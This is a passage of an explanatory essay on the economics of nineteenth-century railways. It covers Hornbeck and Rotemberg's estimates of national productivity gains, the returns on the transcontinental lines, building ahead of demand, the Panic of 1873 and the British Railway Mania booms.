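In a market that works perfectly, a firm keeps buying inputs until the last dollar it spends brings in only a dollar. Adding inputs or moving them between counties then gains society nothing. Hornbeck and Rotemberg found that factories in the average county spent only 80 cents on inputs for each dollar of revenue. They attribute the 20-cent difference to *market distortions*, meaning anything that keeps firms from buying more inputs that would be worth their cost, such as monopoly pricing or scarce credit.

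A county's factories might sell $1 million of goods a year and spend $800,000 on inputs. If a new railroad line brings in customers and output grows by 20 percent with the same machines and methods, revenue rises by $200,000 and costs by $160,000, so the county creates an extra $40,000 a year. The county gains because its factories were producing too little to begin with. The railroad does not remove this distortion. Hornbeck and Rotemberg found that the gaps between revenue and cost did not shrink when market access rose.

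The national gain depends on where the extra inputs come from. If they come from a county with the same gap, the country gains nothing, because that county loses $40,000. If they come from a county with a smaller gap, the country gains the difference. Chicago Booth's *Where Does New Technology Have the Biggest Impact?* gives the example of linens: selling more linens with a 10 percent profit margin adds more than selling more with a 5 percent margin. If the inputs come from outside the country, as immigrants did, the country keeps the whole gain.

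This is also why the social saving is no longer an upper limit. Suppose a mill ships 1,000 tons by rail and would have to pay $2 more a ton without the railroad. The social saving is $2,000. In a perfect market, that is the most that could be lost, even if the mill would ship only 400 tons at the higher price. The mill would stop shipping the other 600 tons over a $2 rise in freight, so they can't be worth more than $2 a ton above their cost.

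Now suppose each ton sells for $40 and takes $32 of inputs, which would earn no more than that elsewhere. Giving up 600 tons then loses at least $8 a ton, or $4,800, and shipping the remaining 400 tons costs $800 more. The total loss is at least $5,600, almost three times the social saving.

With distortions, society therefore loses more, rather than less, the more shippers cut back when prices rise. Land values can also fail to reflect the gain, because much of it goes to the owners of firms.

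### The country without railroads

To get a national figure, Hornbeck and Rotemberg built a model in which people, goods and capital move between counties, then removed the railroads of 1890 from it. The result depends mainly on how many people the country would have had without them.

| Assumed fall in US population | Loss of productivity, percent of national income | Fall in real wages |
|---|---|---|
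| None | 5.5 | 33% |
| 33 percent | 14 | 22% |
| 51 percent | 20 | 13% |
| 66 percent | 27 | none |

With the population fixed, workers crowd into counties near water, and the loss comes only from inputs moving to places with smaller gaps. Hornbeck and Rotemberg add Fogel's 2.7 percent for the extra cost of transport, which brings the total to about 8 percent of national income, three times Fogel's figure. The 2.7 percent covers only farm goods. Using Fogel's rougher figure of 4.7 percent for all freight would raise the total to about 10 percent.

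In the last row, people leave the United States or never move there, until real wages are as high as they were with railroads. The loss of 27 percent equals about 12 years of productivity growth in manufacturing, whereas Fogel estimated a delay of months.

A short calculation accounts for most of the 27 percent loss. The average gap across the whole economy, farms included, is 13.2 cents per dollar of revenue. Without railroads, the country would use about a third as many inputs, a fall of 1.11 in logarithms. Businesses' total revenue is 1.6 times national income, because firms also sell materials to each other. Multiplying 0.132 by 1.11 and by 1.6 gives a fall of 0.23 in logarithms, or about 21 percent. The other 6 percentage points come from differences between counties.

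This figure measures the output the country would have lost beyond the cost of the inputs it no longer used, not the whole fall in GDP. The technology-policy think tank ITIF (2020) misread an early draft when it reported that American GDP would have been 25 percent lower in 1890 without the railroad, and compared railroads to broadband. Without the railroad, the country would also have had two thirds fewer people, so GDP would have fallen by much more than a quarter.

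A separate problem with the 8 percent total is that it understates workers' losses, since real wages fall by a third in the same scenario. Hornbeck and Rotemberg warn that productivity is different from welfare, and they don't weigh workers' losses against anyone else's. Judging what railroads did for ordinary Americans therefore also requires the last column of the table.

### The population assumption

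A fall of 66 percent seems too large, because it would have left the country with fewer people than in 1870, when the population was 39 percent below its 1890 level. The 33 percent row removes everyone born abroad and the American-born children of white immigrants. A 66 percent fall would also require losing about as many other people, through emigration or fewer births.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg's evidence for a large response comes from moves inside the United States. Over the first decade, workers moved between counties about 77 percent as much as the model predicts, and applying this share to the whole population gives the 51 percent row. But crossing an ocean is harder than moving between counties, so the response from abroad was probably weaker. A loss of 14 percent seems more plausible to me than 27 percent, and even that estimate assumes no immigrant would have come to a country without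 railroads.

 

Hornbeck and Rotemberg count only the United States, so the 21 points that come from the country having more inputs may partly be a transfer from elsewhere. Migrants would otherwise have worked in Europe, and if European firms also spent less on inputs than they earned, a world estimate would have to subtract the gain Europe lost. On the other hand, the 27 percent case holds real wages fixed, so it leaves out any gains to workers.

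### Whether the gaps are distortions

If there were no gaps between revenue and cost, Hornbeck and Rotemberg's productivity loss would be zero, whatever happened to the population. Their estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the gap of 20 cents per dollar of revenue is really a distortion. Some of it could be costs that the census missed. Enumerators had trouble valuing the labour of owners who worked in their own shops, and firms may not have reported rented land and equipment. If factories actually spent 90 cents per dollar of revenue, the gain from each extra dollar of sales would be half as large.

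Some evidence suggests that the gaps are real. They tended to be smaller where nationally chartered banks were more active, which is consistent with scarce credit holding firms back. They are no larger than the gaps economists measure in modern American manufacturing. When Hornbeck and Rotemberg used other ways of measuring labour and capital costs, the estimated loss fell from 27 percent to between 20 and 24 percent.

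Farming is a bigger source of uncertainty. They had no detailed data on farm costs, so they assumed that farms in each county had the same gaps as its factories. If farms had no gaps, the estimated loss falls to 16.5 percent, or 4.6 percent with a fixed population. Their 99 percent confidence interval of 24.7 to 26.9 percent reflects only chance variation in the measured gaps, which affects the estimate much less than the assumption about farms does.

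### Letting canal companies choose the canals

Hornbeck and Rotemberg also estimated the loss if Fogel's proposed canals had replaced the railroads, and it fell only from 26.7 to 23.5 percent. But companies might have built different canals. Swisher's *Reassessing Railroads and Growth* (2017) simulated an America without railroads, in which canal companies choose their own routes to maximize profit. In a typical outcome, output in 1861 was 45 percent lower than its actual level.

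In the simulation without railroads, companies built about six times as many canal links as the country actually had, yet many places were still cut off. This was partly because a new canal increases traffic on other companies' canals, and its builder earns nothing from that. Swisher also concludes that canals and railroads complemented each other, so that losing one made the other less profitable. That is hard to reconcile with the sixfold increase in canal links, although companies did build 45 percent fewer railroad links in the simulation without canals.

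Swisher acknowledges that the 45 percent is an upper limit, because better transport is the only source of growth in the model. Putting one of the simulated canal networks into Fogel's calculation gives a loss of less than 10 percent. So the difference from Fogel comes mostly from how strongly output responds to transport costs in the model, and little from the choice of canals.

### The return on the network and the railroads' share

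Hornbeck and Rotemberg used their main estimate to calculate the railroads' social return. In 1890 the railroads earned about $285 million for shareholders and lenders. Higher land values were worth another $414 million a year, and the productivity gain was worth $3,204 million. The total gain of $3,903 million was a social return of 48 percent on the $8,121 million that the railroads and their land had cost. Shareholders and lenders received only 7 percent of that gain, a return of 3.5 percent on the cost.

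Both percentages depend on the assumption that two thirds of the population would have been missing. Changing the productivity gain while keeping the other two items the same gives the following results.

| Productivity gain | Social return | Railroads' share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 27 percent of national income | 48% | 7% |
| 14 percent | 29% | 12% |
| 5.5 percent | 17% | 21% |
| None | 9% | 41% |

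The figure in the last row is close to 8 percent, the average mortgage rate at the time. Without distortions, the network as a whole looks like an acceptable but not spectacular investment for society.

In every row, investors received less than half of the gain, which gives defenders of booms a good argument. Investors who count only their own earnings will stop building while more lines would still benefit the country, so a mania that pushes them further could do some good. Whether it did depends on how much the extra lines added, which the 7 percent doesn't measure because it is an average over the whole network.

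### The last lines built

Hornbeck and Rotemberg come closest to valuing later lines when they estimate what productivity would have been in 1890 if the network had stopped growing earlier. They estimate that it would have been 9.9 percent lower with only the railroads of 1870. With those of 1880, it would have been 2.6 percent lower, or 0.7 percent lower with the population fixed, even though the network roughly doubled in length during the 1880s.

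They don't calculate a return on the lines built in the 1880s, but it can be roughly estimated. If those lines cost about $4 billion, half of the total, their annual productivity gain was worth about 8 percent of their cost, compared with 39 percent for the whole network. With a fixed population, the figures are 2 percent and 8 percent. These are not full returns because they leave out the railroads' earnings and the gain in land values. They also measure the gain as of 1890, when some of the places the lines served were not yet fully settled. Still, the 1880s lines seem to have added about a fifth to a quarter as much productivity per dollar as the network as a whole.

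Even this is an average over a decade of building, which included first lines into new territory as well as rivals to existing ones. The method can't measure the value of a rival line. Market access depends on the cheapest route between two counties, and the calculation assumes that every railroad charges the same rate per mile. A second line along the same route doesn't make shipping any cheaper, so its measured value is zero.

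A real rival line might have relieved crowded track or forced rates down. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that doubling rates would have cut productivity by 8.7 percent, or by 1.4 percent with the population fixed. If surplus lines kept rates well below what they would otherwise have been, they benefited the country even when they carried little traffic. Measuring that benefit would require knowing how much of the fall in rates was due to the surplus lines, which neither study estimates.

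## American lines built ahead of demand

A railroad is *built ahead of demand* if it opens before there is enough traffic to pay for it, in the hope that traffic will follow. Many people in the nineteenth century thought most American railroads were built this way. In 1860 the New Orleans *Picayune* claimed that nine tenths of the country's lines had first run through uncut woods, unploughed prairie and wild valleys. Salomon Van Oss, a British investment adviser, wrote in 1893 that the American railroad "came in advance of the settlers".

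The national estimates can't show whether building ahead of demand paid off, because they value the network as it stood in 1890, regardless of when each line opened. Historians have had to study particular regions and companies instead.

### Midwestern lines before the Civil War

The Midwest had no railroads at the start of 1836. By 1856, companies were laying three quarters of the country's new track there. In a 1965 book, Albert Fishlow asked whether these lines had started the region's growth or followed it. He looked for three signs that a line had been built ahead of demand. Lenders would have wanted extra interest on its construction bonds, in case the traffic never came. The line would have earned little at first and become profitable only later. And few people would have lived along the route before the track arrived.

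Fishlow concluded that railway companies had built where growth was already under way, rather than ahead of demand, and that most of the lines made money from the beginning.

The settlement test has a weakness, since farmers who arrived before the track may have come because they heard a railroad was on its way. *Did Railroads Induce or Follow Economic Growth?* (Atack, Bateman and colleagues, 2009) measured the railroad's effect more directly. It took 278 Midwestern counties that had no railroad in 1850 and compared those that got one by 1860 with those that didn't, using figures from 1840 to allow for earlier growth. Railroads had little or no effect on population density, as Fishlow had believed, but they accounted for more than half of the rise in the share of people living in towns. Some of that growth may have come at the expense of other towns, which a comparison of counties can't rule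 out.

### The Union Pacific

The country between the Missouri River and California was much emptier than the Midwest, so building a railroad there required government help. The Pacific Railroad Act of 1862 gave two companies land and cheap loans to build the first transcontinental railroad. The Central Pacific built east from Sacramento and the Union Pacific built west from Omaha, and they met in Utah in May 1869. The line cost about $65 million in 1860 prices, and the loans came to more than $37 million.

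Fogel's first book, *The Union Pacific Railroad: A Case in Premature Enterprise* (1960), examined whether the eastern part had been worth building. He calculated the private return without government aid by dividing the company's net earnings for each year from 1870 to 1879 by what it had spent on construction, and the average was 11.6 percent. He then added the gains to farmers and other producers along the route to get a social return of 29.9 percent.

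Fogel called the line "premature" because private investors were not ready to build it, although it turned out to pay. Before the railroad existed, they would not buy the company's bonds on ordinary terms, and he inferred that they expected it to lose money. Smith (2011), a historian reviewing a later book on the transcontinentals, writes that Fogel's railroad ran through a region that "could not really support it". That is hard to reconcile with earnings of 11.6 percent.

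The economist Lloyd Mercer objected to Fogel's arithmetic in *Rates of Return for Land-Grant Railroads* (1970). He argued that Fogel made the social return too low by leaving out the gains to passengers and to people shipping goods between regions. But Fogel also left out a cost to the government, because the companies put off part of the yearly interest on their loans until the loans fell due, and paid no interest on the part they put off. And Fogel's average of ten yearly ratios is not a true rate of return, which is the discount rate at which receipts equal costs over the life of the investment.

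### The Central Pacific

Mercer did this for the Central Pacific and the lines it owned or leased, up to 1889. By then much of the original railroad would have worn out, since track lasted about ten years, equipment twenty and structures fifty. To calculate the social return, he started with the company's earnings, added the rise in land values in counties close enough for farmers to reach the line by wagon at a profit, added the savings to people who shipped goods between regions, and subtracted the cost of the government loans.

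Fleisig's *The Central Pacific Railroad and the Railroad Land Grant Controversy* (1975) reports a private return of 12.9 percent without the land grant and 14.1 percent with it. Mercer's estimates of the social return ranged from 12.7 to 35.2 percent, and he preferred 24.1. The range is wide partly because he tried several ways of dating the rise in land values. At the low end, people other than the owners gained nothing on balance.

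Mercer thought this kind of calculation was more reliable for one company than for the whole network, because removing the Central Pacific would barely have changed the rest of the economy. The calculation is weakest in how it measures gains from land. If the railroad drew settlers who would otherwise have farmed somewhere else, some of the rise in land values near the track came at the expense of land values there. The gain also includes only what the land was worth to its new owners, and neither Fogel nor Mercer subtracted the losses of the Native Americans who had lived on it.

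### What investors could have expected

Duran (2010), in *A Model of Formation of Profit Expectations of Theodore Judah*, disputes Fogel's inference about investors. During the Civil War the government was borrowing heavily and foreign lenders had mostly stopped lending to Americans, so the railroad's failure to sell bonds is weak evidence about its prospects.

Duran examined the surveys that promoters wrote before construction. Theodore Judah, the engineer behind the Central Pacific, based his forecast on what people already paid to move goods. After the Nevada gold rush of 1859, wagon traffic over the Sierra Nevada was worth $5.7 million a year. Judah expected a railroad from Sacramento to the mines to cost $13.3 million and make $3.7 million a year, a return of 28 percent. Duran rebuilt this kind of forecast with cautious assumptions and information available at the time. Both the line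 to the mines and the longer line from Nevada to Omaha should have looked profitable without subsidies, so by this test the railroad followed demand.

The test is convincing for the line to the mines, where the wagons were already running. The longer line depended on taking trade with California and China from ships, and much of that traffic didn't come. The historian Richard White told the magazine Governing that hardly any freight crossed the country by rail after 1869. Until the 1880s or 1890s, Californian railroads took goods to San Francisco Bay and ships carried them on. In a note to his book on the transcontinentals, available online in the Spatial History Project's *Railroaded*, White concludes that the two companies could make money as regional railroads but not as a transcontinental one. So the promoters may have made a reasonable forecast that turned out to be wrong.

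They also had reasons to build that didn't depend on traffic. The four men who controlled the Central Pacific also controlled the firms that built it, and they paid themselves in cash and shares. Fleisig calculated that they would have earned 90 percent a year on their initial $60,000 even if they had invested it all in 1861, received nothing until 1869 and ended up with worthless shares. With more realistic timing, the return was over 400 percent a year. Promoters who earn this much from construction will build a line whether or not anyone is going to use it, as long as somebody else supplies most of the money.

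Fleisig's evidence also bears on Fishlow's bond test. In September 1868 the Central Pacific's main bonds yielded 5.8 percent, compared with 7.1 percent for the average railroad bond, so lenders evidently thought the company was safer than most. But by then it had government loans, and Congress had agreed that private bondholders would be paid before the government. A subsidized line's bonds can therefore have low yields even when its traffic alone would not make it look safe to lenders.

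### The value of waiting

A high social return doesn't prove that a railroad opened at the right time. Suppose a line costs 100 and the discount rate is 5 percent. It runs through empty country, so it yields society only 1 a year for the first ten years. Then the region fills up, and the line yields 40 a year forever. The line's rate of return is nearly 13 percent, but society would still do better by waiting to build it.

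| | Build now | Build in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Value today of gains in the first ten years | 8 | 0 |
| Value today of later gains | 491 | 491 |
| Value today of the cost | 100 | 61 |
| Net gain | 399 | 430 |

A line was built too early if its gains in the first years are smaller than the interest on its cost, which here is 5 a year. The average return over the line's life doesn't show this, because the later gains outweigh the early ones. A historian who measured only the second decade would find a return of 40 percent. Real railroads also wear out, and a company that built ten years early would have to replace its first rails just as the traffic arrived.

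The table assumes that settlers arrive on the same date whether or not there is a railroad. If they come only because of the railroad, waiting ten years to build it also delays the good years by ten years, and the net gain falls to 245. Even a two-year delay in settlement would reverse the result, because the net gain from waiting would be 385, less than from building at once. The argument about timing therefore depends largely on Fishlow's question of whether railroads lead or follow settlement.

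In the Midwest of the 1850s, railroads seem to have mostly followed settlement, since Atack and colleagues found that they had only a small effect on population density. On the Great Plains, many places had no navigable rivers and too little wood and water for easy wagon travel, so settlement probably depended on railroads much more.

The Union Pacific does well on this test, despite Fogel's subtitle. By Fogel's figures, it returned an average of 11.6 percent to its owners alone in its first ten years of operation, more than the roughly 7 percent that railroad bonds paid, so postponing the line would have cost society more than it saved. But a ten-year average could hide a poor start, and the line had little competition in the 1870s, while later transcontinentals had to share the traffic.

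Subsidies bring construction forward by only a limited number of years, and Mercer cites the historian Robert Riegel's suggestion that land grants did so by ten to fifteen years at most. The value of the subsidies is therefore the value of having the lines for those years, minus the interest on building them early. Mercer later applied Fishlow's profit test to six American systems and one Canadian system that received land grants, in *Building Ahead of Demand* (1974). Mercer notes there that opening a region early does little for its development if the line's social return is below what the capital could have earned elsewhere.

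### Richard White's case against the transcontinentals

White argues in *Railroaded* (2011) that the transcontinentals were built much too early and may have done more harm than good. *Railroad hyperbole echoes all the way down to the dot-com frenzy* (2012) reports a talk in which he said that waiting thirty or forty years "would have been much better". He suggested that Native Americans would have had more time to adjust and might have kept better reservations, ranchers would not have overgrazed the Plains, and settlers would not have moved onto land that couldn't support them. The railroads would also have been built during the Progressive Era, when he thinks there would have been less corruption. He cautioned that he was making all this up, as anyone describing events that never happened has to.

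In the example above, waiting thirty years would cut the net gain from 399 to 162, because society would lose twenty years in which the line yielded 40. White's case therefore holds only if demand stayed low for decades or the usual calculations leave out large losses, and he argues both.

The strongest evidence on demand concerns the later lines. Companies built several transcontinentals roughly parallel to one another, and Kansas, Colorado and North Dakota had very dense networks for their small populations. By the 1890s many of the companies could not pay the interest on their debt. White compares North Dakota, where the Northern Pacific had a land grant, with South Dakota, where no major railroad did. He told Governing that in South Dakota companies built lines where people needed them, farms were smaller and settlement was denser. The comparison covers only two states, and both got railroads,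 so it supports the view that subsidies put lines in the wrong places but not that the West should have gone without railroads.

The economist Dan Bogart (2013) accepts much of this in a review of the book. He calls the possible waste of capital White's most powerful criticism but thinks White hasn't proved it, because he would have to show that the money could have earned more elsewhere. Returns in Europe were falling in the late nineteenth century, and British investors did better on foreign railroads than on British ones, so there may not have been a better use for the money. Bogart also points out that White sometimes counts transfers as costs to society. A land grant moves land from the public to a company without using anything up. When farmers near a city lose customers to farmers on the frontier, the frontier farmers and the city's shoppers together gain more than the nearby farmers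 lose.

Huneke (2012), an economist who wrote his dissertation on the Union Pacific, is harsher. White measured the transcontinentals' effect on the West by comparing income per person in the western states before and after the railroads arrived. Huneke objects that White didn't adjust for falling prices, that crop failures and mining booms also affected incomes, and that the comparison leaves out gains to the rest of the country. He also asks whether White is measuring the effect of building too early or the effect of western railroads in general. That is a fair complaint, since a railroad opened in 1900 would also have led to overgrazing and the loss of Native American land, unless the delay had reduced the harm.

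Huneke and White disagree most about Native Americans and the buffalo. Huneke says the railroads had little effect on either. Settlers had been pushing Native Americans westward since long before the first American railroad, and the army fought the Plains wars mostly on horseback and on foot. Hunters killed so many buffalo because of a new way of tanning hides, and shipped many of the hides from Dodge City, Kansas, which was not on the first transcontinental line.

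But the hides still went to eastern factories by rail, so the tanning process and the railroad both helped make the hunt profitable. The American Social History Project's *Background Essay on Iron Horses and Indians* adds that trains brought the farmers and ranchers who settled the Plains, as well as soldiers for the wars. Huneke is probably right that Native Americans would have lost most of their land even without the Union Pacific. White's argument depends on whether they would have lost it as fast, or on terms as bad, and nobody has quantified the difference.

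White also objects to citing the high returns that Mercer found. He writes that the companies' books were so corrupt that it is very hard to make a definitive case about either railroad. The same problem weakens any claim that the railroads were a waste.

### The Panic of 1873

Estimates for single lines also leave out what happened to the rest of the economy when the funding stopped. Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, summarizes the boom and crash in his book *1873*. Between 1865 and 1872 the American network doubled from 35,000 to 70,000 miles. At the peak in the early 1870s, railway companies spent $400 million a year on construction, nearly 5 percent of GDP. They raised more than three quarters of the money by selling bonds. A company can stop paying dividends in a bad year, but it has to pay interest on its bonds or default.

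By late 1872 only about 100 of 350 railroad companies were paying dividends. Ahamed blames duplicate lines and building in thinly populated states, and names Michigan, Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Fishlow found that in the 1850s, lines in this region were profitable from the start. Both could be right if companies built the good routes first and the rest during the boom after the Civil War.

The crash began with the Northern Pacific, a planned line from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast. Jay Cooke, the country's most prominent banker, had promised to raise $100 million for it. By the start of 1873 he had raised $14 million, and the company had laid less than a third of the track. Cooke began lending it his own bank's deposits, which customers could withdraw at any time. On September 18 the big New York banks stopped lending to him, and his bank closed. The New York Stock Exchange suspended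 trading for ten days. Within two years a third of all railroad bonds had stopped paying interest, and companies had almost stopped building new lines.

The slump lasted 65 months, from October 1873 to March 1879, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research, which keeps the standard dates for American recessions. It is the longest on the bureau's list.

The railroads were only one cause of the slump. Ahamed also points to the war between France and Prussia in 1870, which unsettled the European markets that had supplied much of the capital. European investors had also grown wary of American railroads because of their scandals. Overbuilding left the companies unable to survive a shortage of credit, but part of that shortage came from abroad. How much the railroads contributed to the five years of weak output is a matter of judgement.

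A full account of the boom would subtract from its benefits the part of the slump that railroad finance caused, the cost of lines that added less than they cost, the interest on lines that opened too soon, and the losses to Native Americans and the environment. It should not also subtract the defaulted bonds, because the country used up the iron and labour when it built the lines, and a default only settles who bears the loss. The account should also allow for the building that the crash prevented. Ahamed estimates that the crash of 1873 set the network back by half a decade, so the country lost some of the years it had gained in the boom.

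Suppose the slump held output 4 percent below normal for five years and railroads caused a quarter of that. Their share of the loss would be 5 percent of one year's output, about as much as Fogel thought railroads saved on all freight in 1890. The whole network could easily make up for that over the following decades. But most of it would have been built even in a smaller boom, so the extra lines alone would have to make up for the loss, after covering their own cost.

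## The British Railway Mania

By the time American railroads crashed in 1873, Britain had been through three railway booms. American companies had raised most of their money by selling bonds, but British companies in the first two booms raised most of theirs from shareholders, nearly all of them private individuals. "Railway Mania" usually means the second boom, in the 1840s, which was the largest relative to the economy. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) compares the spending in all three booms.

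| Boom | Spending | Share of one year's national income | Miles open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1830s | £80 million | about 16% | 2,240 by 1844 |
| 1840s | £160 million | more than 25% | 2,240 in 1844, 6,890 in 1851 |
| 1860s | £170 million | nearly 20% | 10,433 in 1860, 15,537 in 1870 |

The share for the 1840s comes from converting Odlyzko's estimate that the same effort would have cost the United States about $4 trillion in 2010.

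### The 1830s

The first boom followed the success of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. Someone who bought a £50 share in a new railway paid a deposit, often a few pounds, and owed the rest whenever the company called for it. Share prices collapsed after 1836, but companies kept calling for money for about six years, through depressions and a crisis in 1839 that nearly closed the Bank of England. In 1838 and 1839 Britain spent about 2 percent of national income a year on railways.

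*This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) follows one £50 share in the London and South Western Railway. An owner who met every call and took up every new share on offer had paid £95.50 by the end of 1843. The holding was then worth £172, and it soon paid 9.7 percent a year on the money invested. Most shareholders waited longer for lower returns. In January 1840, investors in the main companies, excluding the three best lines, had paid £18.0 million for shares with a market value of £14.9 million.

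Profits then improved. Dividends at 52 established companies rose from 4.3 percent of paid-up capital in early 1843 to 7.3 percent in July 1847, while government bonds paid about 3 percent. Promoters had promised 10 to 15 percent, but Odlyzko still counts the boom as a success for investors who held on. He argues that it was not a bubble in the economist's sense, because later earnings justified the prices.

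### The 1840s

That success encouraged a much bigger boom. Parliament had to approve each line, because companies needed the power to buy land from unwilling owners. It authorised 91 miles in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, as Odlyzko reports in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010). In 1850 it authorised only 8 miles. Spending peaked in 1847 at £44 million, when the whole national budget was about £50 million. Odlyzko also reports that railway labourers outnumbered the British Army by about two to one that year.

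Odlyzko has also reconstructed what investors at the height of the boom expected the system to look like by 1853.

| | Expected for 1853 | Actual in 1853 |
|---|---|---|
| Money invested | £265 million | £265 million |
| Miles open | 11,500 | 6,805 |
| Cost per mile | £23,000 | £38,900 |
| Yearly revenue per mile | £3,000 | £2,530 |

He warns that some of the expected figures are rough, but the gaps are too large for that to matter much. The same money bought about 40 percent fewer miles than expected, and each mile earned less.

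The East Anglian Railway was one of the worst cases in Odlyzko's *The Railway Mania* (2012). Its promoters told Parliament that they would build 87 miles at £8,786 a mile and take in £1,070 a mile each year. By the end of 1848 the company had built 68 miles at £18,342 a mile, and as late as 1855 it took in only £687 a mile. Its annual revenue was therefore 3.7 percent of the construction cost, before operating expenses such as coal and wages.

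The best-known index of railway shares fell by 64 percent between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Charlotte Brontë's shares, which had cost £50 when first issued and once reached £120, were down to £20. The industry's earnings after running costs fell from 5.48 percent of capital in 1845 to 3.31 percent in 1850.

Many writers blame the poor returns on fraud, above all by George Hudson, the "Railway King", who stole from his shareholders and falsified accounts. Odlyzko thinks fraud hid the poor returns for a while but did not cause them. Construction costs stayed high after the collapse, when shareholders were watching closely and companies had begun to hire professional accountants.

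Companies kept building long after their shareholders had lost hope. They had already spent so much that finishing a line for a small return seemed better than abandoning it for nothing. Suppose a line costs 100 and yields society 3 a year, which is worth 60 at a 5 percent discount rate, so it isn't worth starting. Once the company has spent 50, however, another 50 produces a line worth 60, so it should finish. Completing some lines may therefore have benefited the country even though they should never have been started.

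### Who invested

Clergymen and women together pledged only 1.2 percent of the capital for new companies, and workers about 0.1 percent, although popular accounts claim that widows, clergymen and other novices fed the boom. These figures come from Parliament's lists of subscribers, which Campbell and Turner (2012) analysed in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*. Merchants made up 22 percent of subscribers and pledged 31 percent of the capital. The top 1 percent of subscribers pledged almost a third. Directors and promoters also invested heavily but did no better than other experienced investors, which counts against the theory that insiders used the boom to profit at outsiders' expense.

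The lists leave out many of the people most likely to have been novices. The list for the peak of the boom names only people who subscribed £2,000 or more, and neither list covers people who bought shares later on the stock exchange. Campbell and Turner note that the original subscribers made the largest profits. So there is good evidence that experienced businessmen started the railways, but weaker evidence about who ended up holding the shares.

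Odlyzko calls the misjudgment by experienced people a collective hallucination, because reliable figures available at the time showed that there would not be enough traffic. In *Myopic rationality in a Mania*, Campbell (2012) found that investors forecast short-term changes in dividends well but could not predict longer-term ones. The accounting of the time may help reconcile the two views. Odlyzko describes companies that counted revenue from every mile they had opened but paid dividends only on the capital for completed branches. Dividends could therefore keep rising while a company built lines that would later reduce them, and an investor who forecast dividends a year ahead would have been right until about 1847.

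Partly paid shares made the boom larger because investors did not have to pay the full cost of the lines until construction was under way. Someone who put down £5 on a £50 share doubled their money if the full share rose 10 percent in value, and £50 could back ten companies instead of one. Campbell (2013), in *Deriving the railway mania*, argues that this let promoters finance many schemes at once, and that share prices fell when the companies called for the rest of the money.

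### The 1860s

By 1860 towns without a railway were desperate to get one, but hardly anybody wanted ordinary railway shares, so building contractors and financiers found other ways to fund new lines. A contractor would accept a new company's bonds as payment, borrow against them from a bank, and build with the loan. When a company reached its legal borrowing limit, it could issue a "Lloyd's bond", which was a promise to pay for particular goods or services and did not legally count as a loan. Between 1850 and 1870, ordinary shares fell from 62 to 43 percent of railway capital.

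Some new lines made money mainly because they threatened the business of existing ones. Promoters would get permission for a line linking the territories of two established companies, then offer it to both. Whichever company bought it could take traffic from the other, so the line could sell for a good price even if existing lines could have carried all its traffic.

The boom ended with the failure of Overend, Gurney, a large London lender, in May 1866 and another fall in railway shares in 1867. Many companies did very badly, but the industry was so large by then that its earnings fell only from 4.37 percent of capital in 1865 to 4.01 percent in 1867, and reached 4.83 percent in 1872.

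In June 1866 a letter writer to *The Times* was already claiming that even overpriced railways that ruined their investors were a net benefit to the nation. Odlyzko partly agrees. He thinks careful investors would have built very little and a better way of paying for railways would have taken a long time to arrange, though a more centralised approach could have produced a much better network. He told Harford that it is debatable whether the social gains of the 1860s outweighed the private losses. Some of those losses were only transfers, such as fees to lenders and financiers.

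### What passengers and shippers gained

Gary Hawke estimated that the social saving from railways on freight in 1865 was 4.1 percent of national income. His estimate for passengers was larger, at 7.3 percent of the income of England and Wales, but Leunig (2006), in *Time is Money*, found two problems with it.

Hawke had assumed that first-class passengers would otherwise each have paid 2 shillings (24 pence) a mile to hire a post-chaise, a private carriage with relays of horses. Leunig found that this was the price of the whole carriage, which held three or four people, and used 10 pence instead. He also argued that third-class passengers would have walked because they could not have afforded a coach, so railways cost them money but saved them time. These changes cut the estimated saving in fares to 2.6 percent of national income.

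Hawke assigned no value to saved time, arguing that workers could not choose their hours and so could not turn it into pay. Leunig replied that people clearly wanted to save time, since many paid extra for express trains. In the United States, boats were cheaper than trains but most people took the train, so an estimate based only on fares would make passenger railways look harmful.

Economists value travel time by what travellers could have done with it. An hour saved on a business trip is worth an hour's wage, because the traveller can work instead. Studies of what people pay to save time put leisure at about half of take-home pay, although in theory it is worth the same as work time because people can choose how much to work. Leunig used half of take-home pay for leisure time spent in a coach and the full wage for time spent walking.

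In 1865, a 15-mile journey took six hours on foot at 2.5 miles an hour and about 40 minutes by third-class train. The train saved the passenger 5 hours 20 minutes, worth 35 pence at the average third-class traveller's wage of 6.5 pence an hour. After the 15-pence fare, the gain was 20 pence, or about three hours' pay. Leunig calculated average speeds from timetables for 50 busy routes and journeys to 222 smaller towns. Trains averaged 20 miles an hour in 1850 and 28 in 1910, measured in a straight line, compared with 7.8 for coaches.

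| Passengers, England and Wales | 1843 | 1865 | 1912 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social saving, percent of national income | about 1.5 | 5.0 | 14 |
| Part of the saving that was time | about a quarter | about half | about three quarters |
| Rise in consumer surplus, percent of national income | about 1 | 2.9 | 6 |

The consumer surplus row assumes an elasticity of −1, which makes the 1865 social saving 1.7 times the consumer surplus. The ratio is 4.5 on Foreman-Peck's figures, and 7.7 on the alternative assumptions that Leunig also reports, a price fall of 12 to 1 and an elasticity of −1.5. The ratios differ partly because Foreman-Peck compared every journey with a stage coach, which made the fall in cost look larger. Another reason is that the elasticity of −1.5 came from a Scottish railway that cut its fares and improved its carriages at the same time, so the better carriages probably attracted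 some of the new passengers.

The figures for 1912 are the least certain. By then some third-class passengers would have gone by coach or bicycle if there had been no trains, and Leunig had to guess how quickly fares fell after 1865. The time savings include leisure time, so the 14 percent measures what the journeys were worth to people rather than how much lower national income would have been without trains.

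Investors gained little, earning an average return of under 4 percent between 1872 and 1914. Passengers gained mostly because they travelled far more, especially after 1870, when companies began to run cheap, frequent third-class trains. Passenger miles rose about sixteenfold from 1850 to 1912, while the length of the network roughly tripled. The lines became much busier, but this doesn't settle whether the country needed all of them.

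### How Casson designed a shorter network

Mark Casson's alternative network is more directly relevant to this than any social saving. He required it to match the service of 1914 and estimated the traffic between pairs of towns with a *gravity model*, in which travel rises with the size of both towns and falls with the distance between them. The simplest version multiplies the two populations and divides by the distance, so two towns 10 miles apart exchange ten times as many passengers as two equally large towns 100 miles apart.

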